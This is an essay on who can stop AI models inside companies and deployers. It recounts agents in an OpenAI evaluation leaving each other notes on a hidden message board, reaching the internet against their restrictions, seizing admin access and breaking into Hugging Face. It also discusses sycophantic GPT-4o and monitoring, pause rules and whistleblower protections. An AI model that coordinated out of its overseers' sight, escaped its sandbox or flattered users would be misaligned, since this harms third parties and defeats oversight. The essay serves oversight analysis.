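It is fairer to ask whether people could easily have checked a warning than whether they should have believed it. Suppose an outside legal opinion on Robodebt cost A$50,000, and acting on it would have spared people A$752 million in wrongful demands. The opinion would have been worth buying even if it had only a one in 15,000 chance of stopping the scheme. In the Dutch case, a team leader reviewed the CAF-11 file in May 2019 and reported by June 4 that the investigation had been unsound. The managers could have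 ordered the same review in March 2017, even if they doubted everything in Palmen's memo. At Knight, a second technician could have compared the eight servers and found the one that the first technician had missed.

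## Who can stop a model inside an AI company?

In June 2026, staff at OpenAI received a warning that they could have checked fairly easily by asking whether other teams had seen similar behavior. One team had, a month earlier. Staff let a test of the company's AI agents continue without asking, and two weeks later the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

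### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, in computing environments that it meant to keep off the open internet. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working separately left notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet when they were forbidden to.

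On June 27 a cybersecurity tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They found that agents were using the message board and probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

The agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal software service on July 4. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline. They fixed the weaknesses they had identified and rebuilt the service. But OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or see why communication between the agents mattered. The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet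 with a new message board.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. Another internal alert on July 19 finally led staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they realized that their own agents had probably caused the intrusion.

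These warnings failed at different steps. What the team saw in May didn't reach the leaders who needed it in July. The June alert reached people who could recommend a stop, but they judged that it didn't justify one. The July 5 response changed the system quickly but fixed only the part of the problem that the responders understood.

One reason may be that they were treating it as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the Hugging Face intrusion the same way, and only later understood that the models had resorted to unintended strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team will naturally close a hole it finds. Researchers who study why models misbehave might have asked what the agents were looking for, and expected them to find another hole.

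Each warning also looked weaker alone than it did with the others. Suppose that the model is really escaping control in 1% of odd-looking tests, and that each warning is five times as likely in those tests as in harmless ones. One warning raises the chance of a real escape to about 5%, two independent warnings raise it to 20%, and three raise it to 56%. If staff stop a test only when the chance is above 10%, three people who each know of one warning will let the test continue, but one person who knows of any two will stop it.

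It is hard to say how reasonable the June decision was. ExploitGym asks models to hack, so responders who saw hacking may have thought the test was working. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the technical report contains no employee's reasoning (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*), so outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff misread the danger or saw it and thought a pause wasn't worth it. OpenAI itself writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have", which comes much closer to admitting a mistake.

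### An earlier warning about monitoring

Two employees had raised a broader concern months before the breach, according to The New York Times. They told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty Democratic members of Congress cited this account in an October letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The members also noted that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

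This is one newspaper's account of a private exchange, but later events support the employees. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of misbehavior, but they were not running on the evaluations that led to the breach. When OpenAI replayed the records through its new monitors, they flagged the activity more than 30 hours in advance. The replay was an easier test than live monitoring, though, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

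Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, so an evaluation that uses $1 million of computing would need another $200,000. As reported, the executives' answer was about the schedule and didn't address the risk, though they could have argued that the risk didn't justify the expense. Managers gave a similar reply to staff who objected to Robodebt, telling them that the system was working as intended.

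Better monitoring might not have been enough. On June 27 a tool raised an alert and people investigated it, but the evaluation continued.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what should happen after an alert:

1. When a monitor picks up worrying activity, the system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts, such as signs that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people who receive the page can end the experiment.
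3. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The third step reverses the burden of proof. In June the responders continued because they saw no need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue, and they couldn't have, because the agents were probing the network.

That is true only if the June alert would have counted as severe. The alert concerned a scan of the internal network, and a busy team could easily have put it in a lower category. OpenAI is writing criteria for how serious different kinds of behavior are, and these may matter more than the time limit. They should cover odd behavior that has done no harm yet, because the first note on the message board, on May 12, only asked for a missing file.

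False alarms could also weaken the rule. Suppose the monitors watch 200,000 agent runs a day and wrongly raise a severe alert in one of every 20,000. If three people spent half an hour on each of the ten false alarms, that would take 15 hours of staff time a day. After dismissing hundreds of these alerts, people might become too quick to judge new ones "conclusively" false. OpenAI could check for this by having someone else review a sample of dismissed alerts.

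Once somebody decides to stop a run, the decision has to take effect. In July this was slow at OpenAI. Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family by July 23, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. The company has since built a central system that tracks its research workloads. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output now stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Models also stop if the control system itself breaks down. At Knight Capital, by contrast, the router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault.

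If all these parts worked as planned, a run would stop about an hour after a monitor first flagged it. Much of the Hugging Face intrusion took place within 13 hours (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*), so an hour would probably have been fast enough, though it might not be for a quicker attack. OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision, and is working on a way to end evaluations when nobody answers a page.

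OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, and approve a restart. Outsiders can't easily judge such a promise. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) proposes that a checkable answer needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI does fairly well on the last two. It has published its time limits. After the breach, it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

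### Vetoes over training runs

Alerts come after a run has started. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, gives guidelines on what should happen before a run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI describes safety cases for AI as a goal, and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in older industries would be hard.

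*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese-language summary, describes the procedure for approving a training run. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

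The guidelines also call for runs already under way to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. They call for a plan to pause every affected run immediately if anyone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. In late September, OpenAI was still putting all this into practice.

The automatic pause covers alerts that nobody answers, and the 30-minute rule covers alerts that somebody answers but can't dismiss. Neither covers alerts that somebody wrongly dismisses.

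Three vetoes protect less than they seem to if all three leaders rely on the same document, because the leaders are then likely to make the same mistakes. The dissent report could help a good deal by giving them a second source. Its author is assigned the role, which tends to weaken the effect of dissent, but the author also has to assess the risk, and the training team can't simply thank the author and carry on as before.

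凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this should count in their performance reviews. Whether this works depends on how the penalty for an incident compares with the penalty for a delay. Suppose a research leader would lose $100,000 in pay if a run were late and $500,000 if it caused a serious incident. If she considered only her own pay, she would veto the run only if she thought the chance of an incident was above 20%. If a delay cost the company $1 million and an incident would do $200 million of damage, the right threshold would be 0.5%. The head of safety's pay should therefore not depend on finishing runs on time.

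In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project doubts that safety cases can hold back dangerous models at all. He mainly criticizes plans that require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before releasing it. His complaint that such plans act too late applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, because they cover training. His other main complaint, that nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, does apply. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on loose judgment while under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and he expects companies to carry on dangerously with the reviewers' approval.

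The guidelines require the people who want to train the model to make the case for it, so in principle a leader who finds their argument unconvincing should say no. But a leader who applied that standard strictly might never approve a run, and she probably wouldn't keep the job for long. How often leaders use their vetoes would be an early sign of whether the vetoes are real. If OpenAI published the number of runs that its leaders had refused or sent back, outsiders could at least tell whether this ever happens.

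A veto over training would also not have directly stopped the July evaluations. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the people who decided to resume testing on July 7 believed they had repaired the fault. The rule about new problems seems more useful. Agents were already reaching the internet while the main model was in training. If the team that noticed this in May had been able to trigger an automatic review, OpenAI might have paused that training, which later proved to have rewarded such behavior.

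### Who decides on a restart?

On September 20 another OpenAI research model got around its restrictions during training, and later that month the company paused training on its newest models. In *What Would It Take to Restart?*, Zinner (2026) asks whether the company that lost control should be the only one to decide when to try again.

AI companies have no equivalent of the Norwegian inspectorate that decides when halted offshore work can resume, though some people inside and outside OpenAI would like one. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The members of Congress who wrote to Altman asked him to maintain the pause until independent oversight exists.

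An outside body would need access to the models and enough expertise to judge them, and it could be slow. But it wouldn't have a release date to meet. It could also decide only on restarts after serious incidents and leave ordinary pauses to the company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, gives an overview of the company's safeguards. It covers isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, protection against misuse after release, and incident response and disclosure. Including internal use is sensible, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July.

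All of these safeguards need staff willing to report what they see. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal in October has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

### When testers felt uneasy and the numbers looked good

Deciding whether to release a model raises a different problem, because the evidence against release may be only a feeling. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

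In a review published that May, OpenAI said its standard evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so they had no measurements to set against the favorable results. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

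The favorable user figures were weak evidence on this point because people tend to enjoy flattery, so a flattering model may well score higher on a test of whether users like it. The testers' unease was vague, but it was more valuable than another round of user ratings because it came from a different source, and testers could pick up on problems the ratings couldn't measure.

OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, block a release even when the evidence was a matter of judgment and the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, build evaluations for sycophancy, and let some users try updates early and comment on them. Under the new rule, unease is a legitimate reason to delay a release, which should help people who think they need solid data before raising a problem. The rule doesn't give testers a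 veto, and probably shouldn't. If each of 20 testers felt uneasy about 5% of good updates, and any one of them could block a release, about 64% of good updates would fail. It might be better to hold an update for a few days when several testers independently say that something is wrong, and use the time to design a test for it.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Staff may also want a company to act on what a user has written. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to contact Canadian police.

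OpenAI banned the account but didn't alert the police. After the attack, it confirmed this and said the messages had not met its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It later loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new ones.

The employees' concern reached people with authority, who considered it and applied the rule they had. The weak point was the rule, which OpenAI changed only after people had died. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because many people write about violence and never commit any. If one in 5,000 flagged accounts belonged to a future attacker, reporting them all would send the police to 4,999 other people, including novelists and teenagers in distress. To test its rule without waiting for an attack, an organization in this position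 could record every case in which staff argued for a referral and lost, then have someone outside the team review those cases every few months.

### Halting powers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other companies' models have also escaped tests, as OpenAI's did. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

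The leading companies divide the power to halt work in different ways. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of their policies as of 2025, describes three arrangements:

- At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A safety committee of the board oversees them. Under commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, this committee can order the company to halt a release.
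- At Anthropic, high-risk cases go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors. The 2025 policy left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.
- At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" for a dangerous ability requires a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve.

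OpenAI's board committee has the clearest power to say no, but that power covers releases, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so before any release decision. Google DeepMind's councils can withhold approval from a plan, which isn't quite the same as stopping a run. Anthropic's trust is the most independent from management, but it acts by choosing directors, which is a slow way to influence what is happening to a model now.

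None of these bodies could easily have dealt with the alerts at OpenAI. June 27 was a Saturday, and the alerts on July 5 and July 19 both came on Sundays. On weekends, whoever is on call has the power in practice to stop a model. A board or safety council can help that person only in advance, by telling them that they may stop any run they can't explain and that they won't be blamed for a false alarm.

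## When do whistleblower routes work, and what protects people who use them?

People look for a whistleblower route when their managers have refused to act or are themselves the problem. The payslip reviewer would look for one if the director read her memo, accepted that the program was misreading wages, and left it running to save money. Staff who are allowed to stop any run they can't explain have little need for such a route.

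### Five routes outside the chain of command

She could take her concern to five kinds of recipient, listed here from the nearest to the most distant:

| Recipient | What they could do about the payslips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hotline | Pass her report to compliance staff without her name | Compliance staff may answer to the same director |
| Board | Order the director to repair the program | Members hear about the agency mostly from the director |
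| Neutral body, such as an ombudsman | Investigate and publish a finding | Usually can't order a change |
| Regulator | Demand records and order a change | Usually acts only on a breach of the law |
| Press | Tell claimants and politicians | Gives her the least legal protection |

People who receive concerns but work far from the program depend less on the director's goodwill, but they also know less about the program and have to rely on what the agency tells them. Australia's Ombudsman relied on the agency in this way when investigating Robodebt.

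Speaking publicly can work after private questions have failed. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. According to a letter from the lawmakers Warren and Trahan to Sam Altman, Microsoft at first denied this and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

### Why an outside route improves the inside ones

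An outside route can change a decision even if nobody uses it. Suppose the payslip repair would cost the director $200,000, and a public scandal would cost her $2 million. If the reviewer has nowhere else to go, the director can ignore the reviewer at no cost. If there is more than a 10% chance that the reviewer will go to the ombudsman and cause a scandal, the repair is cheaper on average than ignoring the reviewer.

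The SEC pays people whose tips lead to large penalties. According to its annual reports, roughly three-quarters or more of the insiders it paid had first raised the problem within their company. Employers sometimes object that staff will skip internal channels, but most of these insiders used them despite a strong financial reason not to. The figure covers only people whose tips succeeded, so it may not hold for everyone who contacts a regulator.

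A more serious objection is that managers who fear outside scrutiny may avoid finding out about problems. The head of Australia's Department of Human Services, for example, dropped a request for legal advice on Robodebt for fear of the Ombudsman.

### Do internal hotlines prevent trouble?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports made through internal systems at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies whose staff used these systems more faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid less for them. In a 2018 version of the study, use that was one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

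These results suggest that a quiet hotline is more worrying than a busy one. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* counts use as more active when more employees report, they give more information, and managers follow up more often, so a company that installed a hotline but ignored the calls would not qualify.

The study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may both welcome complaints and break fewer laws. Lawsuits and fines also measure harm to the company more than harm to others, such as the cleaner who loses her benefits and may never sue anyone.

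### What happens to people who report

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they report that employees revealed about 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

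That figure probably overstates the danger to an ordinary hotline user. When a manager quietly fixes a problem and thanks the person who reported it, no public fraud case follows, so the study would not include the report. The figure is better evidence of what people risk when they accuse their employer of something serious and the employer resists.

Money seems to offset some of the risk of whistleblowing. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of what it recovers, and many of these cases involve healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards would be hard to apply to AI risks, because a warning that prevents an accident produces no fine to share.

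### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about near misses, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules. It recognized that this would put people off reporting, so in 1976 it had NASA run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead, as the pilots' association explains in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The system works as follows:

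1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of what happened.
2. NASA sends back the part of the form that carries the person's name, stamped with the date, as proof of the report.
3. Analysts remove details that could identify anyone.
4. If the account describes a hazard, NASA alerts people who can deal with it, such as an FAA office, an airport or a manufacturer.
5. The anonymous account goes into a database that anyone can search.

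People who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a reported violation some other way, it can still record the violation but won't fine them or suspend their license. To qualify, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, they must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it, and have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

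NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. This is good evidence that people will report when reporting protects them, but the count doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. NASA doesn't verify the reports and can't order anyone to act on them, so it depends on the authorities it alerts to do so.

A reporting system like the one for pilots could have helped AI companies. If one company had reported that its agents were leaving notes for one another, others could have checked their own tests. But the FAA can offer pilots immunity because it is the body they fear. AI staff are more likely to fear their employer, so a regulator's promise not to fine them would not help them much unless the law also stopped the employer from dismissing them.

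Removing names also protects people less in a small group. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, but if only six people knew about an odd result in a training run, their manager could probably guess who reported it.

### When the feared harm breaks no law

The payslip reviewer can say that the program denies people money they are legally owed. Someone at an AI company may instead fear something that isn't necessarily illegal, such as a new model soon being able to help build a weapon, or a training method making the model's reasoning impossible to monitor.

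Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain why US law poorly protects people who report such fears. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when government employees make them. Federal law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct.

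Contracts made the problem worse. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to:

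- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signers accepted that staff should first try an adequate internal process, where one exists. According to AP, other whistleblowers told the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. In a letter published by Sen. Schatz's office, a group of senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide reporting channels, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

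### What the law protects now

Since then, lawmakers have closed some of the gap:

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, or a violation of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
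| New York's general labor law | Current and former employees and some contractors, in any industry | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Staff, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | A breach of the AI Act | Applies to AI Act reports since August 2026 |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Workers who report dangers from AI | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Not passed |

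Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

Critics say the law covers too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who maintains servers and notices agents passing notes to each other would probably not qualify, because assessing risk isn't her job. The law's threshold for harm is also a problem, because someone who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have had to argue that it could lead to something far worse.

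One argument for narrow coverage is that the people who assess risks are the most likely to understand them. Another is that California also protects employees in any job who report a violation of law, which now includes a violation of SB 53. But employees who aren't experts can still notice something important, and investigators can reject a mistaken report without letting the employer punish the person who made it.

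New York's older law is broader than California's AI law on both points, so it is the exception that Sayidali and colleagues note among the states. The older law matters more here than New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

EU whistleblower law protects only reports about breaches of the law, but failing to deal with a serious AI risk can be a breach, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks. EU organizations with 50 or more staff must have internal reporting channels, as the anti-corruption center U4 notes. Staff can go straight to the authorities instead, and in some circumstances to the public.

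The federal bill would come closest to what the signers of the 2024 letter wanted, because it would protect private-sector staff who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly identical protections that also cover contractors.

The House passed its version of the defense bill in July, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor, according to the government watchdog group POGO (2026). The 50–46 vote to take it up fell short of the 60 votes needed. Senators can't vote on the amendment without a floor debate, so negotiators for the two chambers would probably have to add the protections themselves. They still had time in mid-November, when Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure from the bill (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push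 to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). If the protections don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety staff?

In October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the research group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

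OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began after a September news article about Astra, a new model whose design makes its reasoning less visible to people. The company suspected the three safety researchers it later fired of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats, and found that some had used disappearing messages with him. OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

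All three deny leaking to the press or sharing confidential information outside the company, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that it was because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
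- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked for its removal. She says she opened the email by accident and reported this within minutes, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three dismissals look suspicious because the people involved had investigated the company's worst incident and dealt with its auditor. But people in such jobs handle the most sensitive information and talk to outsiders most often, so they have more opportunities to break the rules. Disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove what was shared.

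The dismissals can frighten colleagues even if OpenAI had good grounds. An employee deciding whether to call an outside auditor knows that three people lost their jobs after such contacts, but doesn't know what they did wrong. OpenAI could reduce this fear by having someone independent review the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets.

Current law might not have helped the three even if their account is accurate. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem. It doesn't protect conversations with outside researchers or private auditors.

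The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman on October 29, led by Greg Casar, also asked what the three dismissed people had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. Constantin reports that they asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They requested answers by November 13, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. It did answer Casar's earlier letter about the break-in, but Rep. Casar's office (2026) called that answer insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released its logs.

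### How much secrecy is justified?

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A rival could copy a model's design, and a hacker could use a description of its weaknesses. Spying is also a threat. A few weeks before the reports about Signal chats, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

These reasons count more against some routes than others. Suppose a company would lose $100 million if its new design became public, and a warning about the design would prevent $500 million of harm if it were right. If a regulator leaked such secrets 1% of the time, reporting to it would cost the company $1 million on average. Under the threshold used for a pause, which is cost divided by harm, the report would be worthwhile if the warning had more than a 0.2% chance of being right. Publishing the design in a newspaper would cost the full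 $100 million, which raises the threshold to 20%. Staff can lower that cost by describing the danger without revealing the design.

Confidentiality is a strong reason to send most concerns to a recipient who can keep secrets, but a weak reason to forbid contact with all outsiders. It also requires clear rules. In April 2024, OpenAI fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. A company that expects its staff to work with outside auditors could list what they may share and name someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day.

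### What companies promise their staff

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Staff can use it to report breaches of the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer and provided a route to the board for reports about that officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which bans retaliation and provides a helpline for concerns of all kinds.

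Anthropic's policy dealt most directly with conflicts of interest in the person receiving reports and with contracts that silence people who leave. OpenAI's covers its own safety rules as well as the law, which helps when a feared harm is legal. But all three companies judge for themselves whether a report has merit and whether a later dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI's policy was in place when the company dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, but it didn't settle whether they had broken the rules or annoyed their managers.

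A company could make its promises easier to check by publishing how many safety concerns it received each year, how many led to a change in a model or a test, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later. If 95% of safety staff normally stayed for the year but only 70% of those who raised concerns did, the board would have good reason to investigate.

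## What would an organization that deploys AI have to build?

When staff at an AI company find a fault in a model, their colleagues can retrain it. A hospital, bank or benefits agency usually can't, because it is a deployer, meaning it uses a system that another company, the developer, built and controls.

A deployer can still change what the system does in its own work. It can stop using the system, keep it away from certain cases, adjust the settings the developer left open, or add a rule that runs before the model does. These all change the system, even though the model stays the same. For anything else, the deployer has to persuade the developer, so its channel for staff concerns has to extend to a separate organization it has a contract with.

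### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers how developers must design high-risk systems, is one of the two articles that bear most directly on a channel for staff concerns. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

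Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the developer or distributor and the national authority that supervises such products. Suspending use therefore requires much less evidence than the proof that NASA's managers demanded from the engineers who were worried about Columbia.

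Neither article applies yet. Both were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including deciding who gets public benefits and triaging emergency patients. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital that bought a triage tool this year might therefore never have to follow these rules if the developer made no significant changes to its design.

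Even when the articles apply, they don't guarantee that the system will be changed. Article 14 lets the overseer override or stop the system, but doing so doesn't fix it. Article 26 lets the deployer decide how to organize oversight, so it doesn't specify who may order a suspension or whether a nurse's manager has to respond to her concerns. It requires the hospital to inform the developer but sets no deadline for a reply. Other parts of the Act require developers to correct systems that break its rules, but a tool could meet every rule and still work poorly for one hospital's patients.

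### What the voluntary standards add

American guidance goes into more detail about switching a system off. *Manage*, part of a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organizations decide in advance which incidents will trigger a shutdown and who is responsible for it. It also recommends having a backup ready, preserving the evidence, looking for the root cause, and setting criteria for putting the system back into use. The advice also covers systems bought from other companies and includes collecting feedback from users. But NIST describes the playbook's suggestions as voluntary, and it is revising the framework behind them.

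ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organization to set up a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system, throughout the system's life, as Aviso Consultancy's *Reporting of concerns* explains. The standard also has organizations allocate responsibilities among their suppliers, although IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* calls it light on detail. A reporting process covers only the first steps a concern has to go through, so a hospital could collect every report its nurses filed and never change the tool.

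### What staff can win together

A single nurse has little bargaining power over software that her hospital has already bought, but employees in Germany can act together and at an earlier stage. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the consent of the works council, which is elected by employees, before it introduces technology designed to monitor their behavior or performance. Courts apply this rule to any technology that could monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, so the employer normally pays for one.

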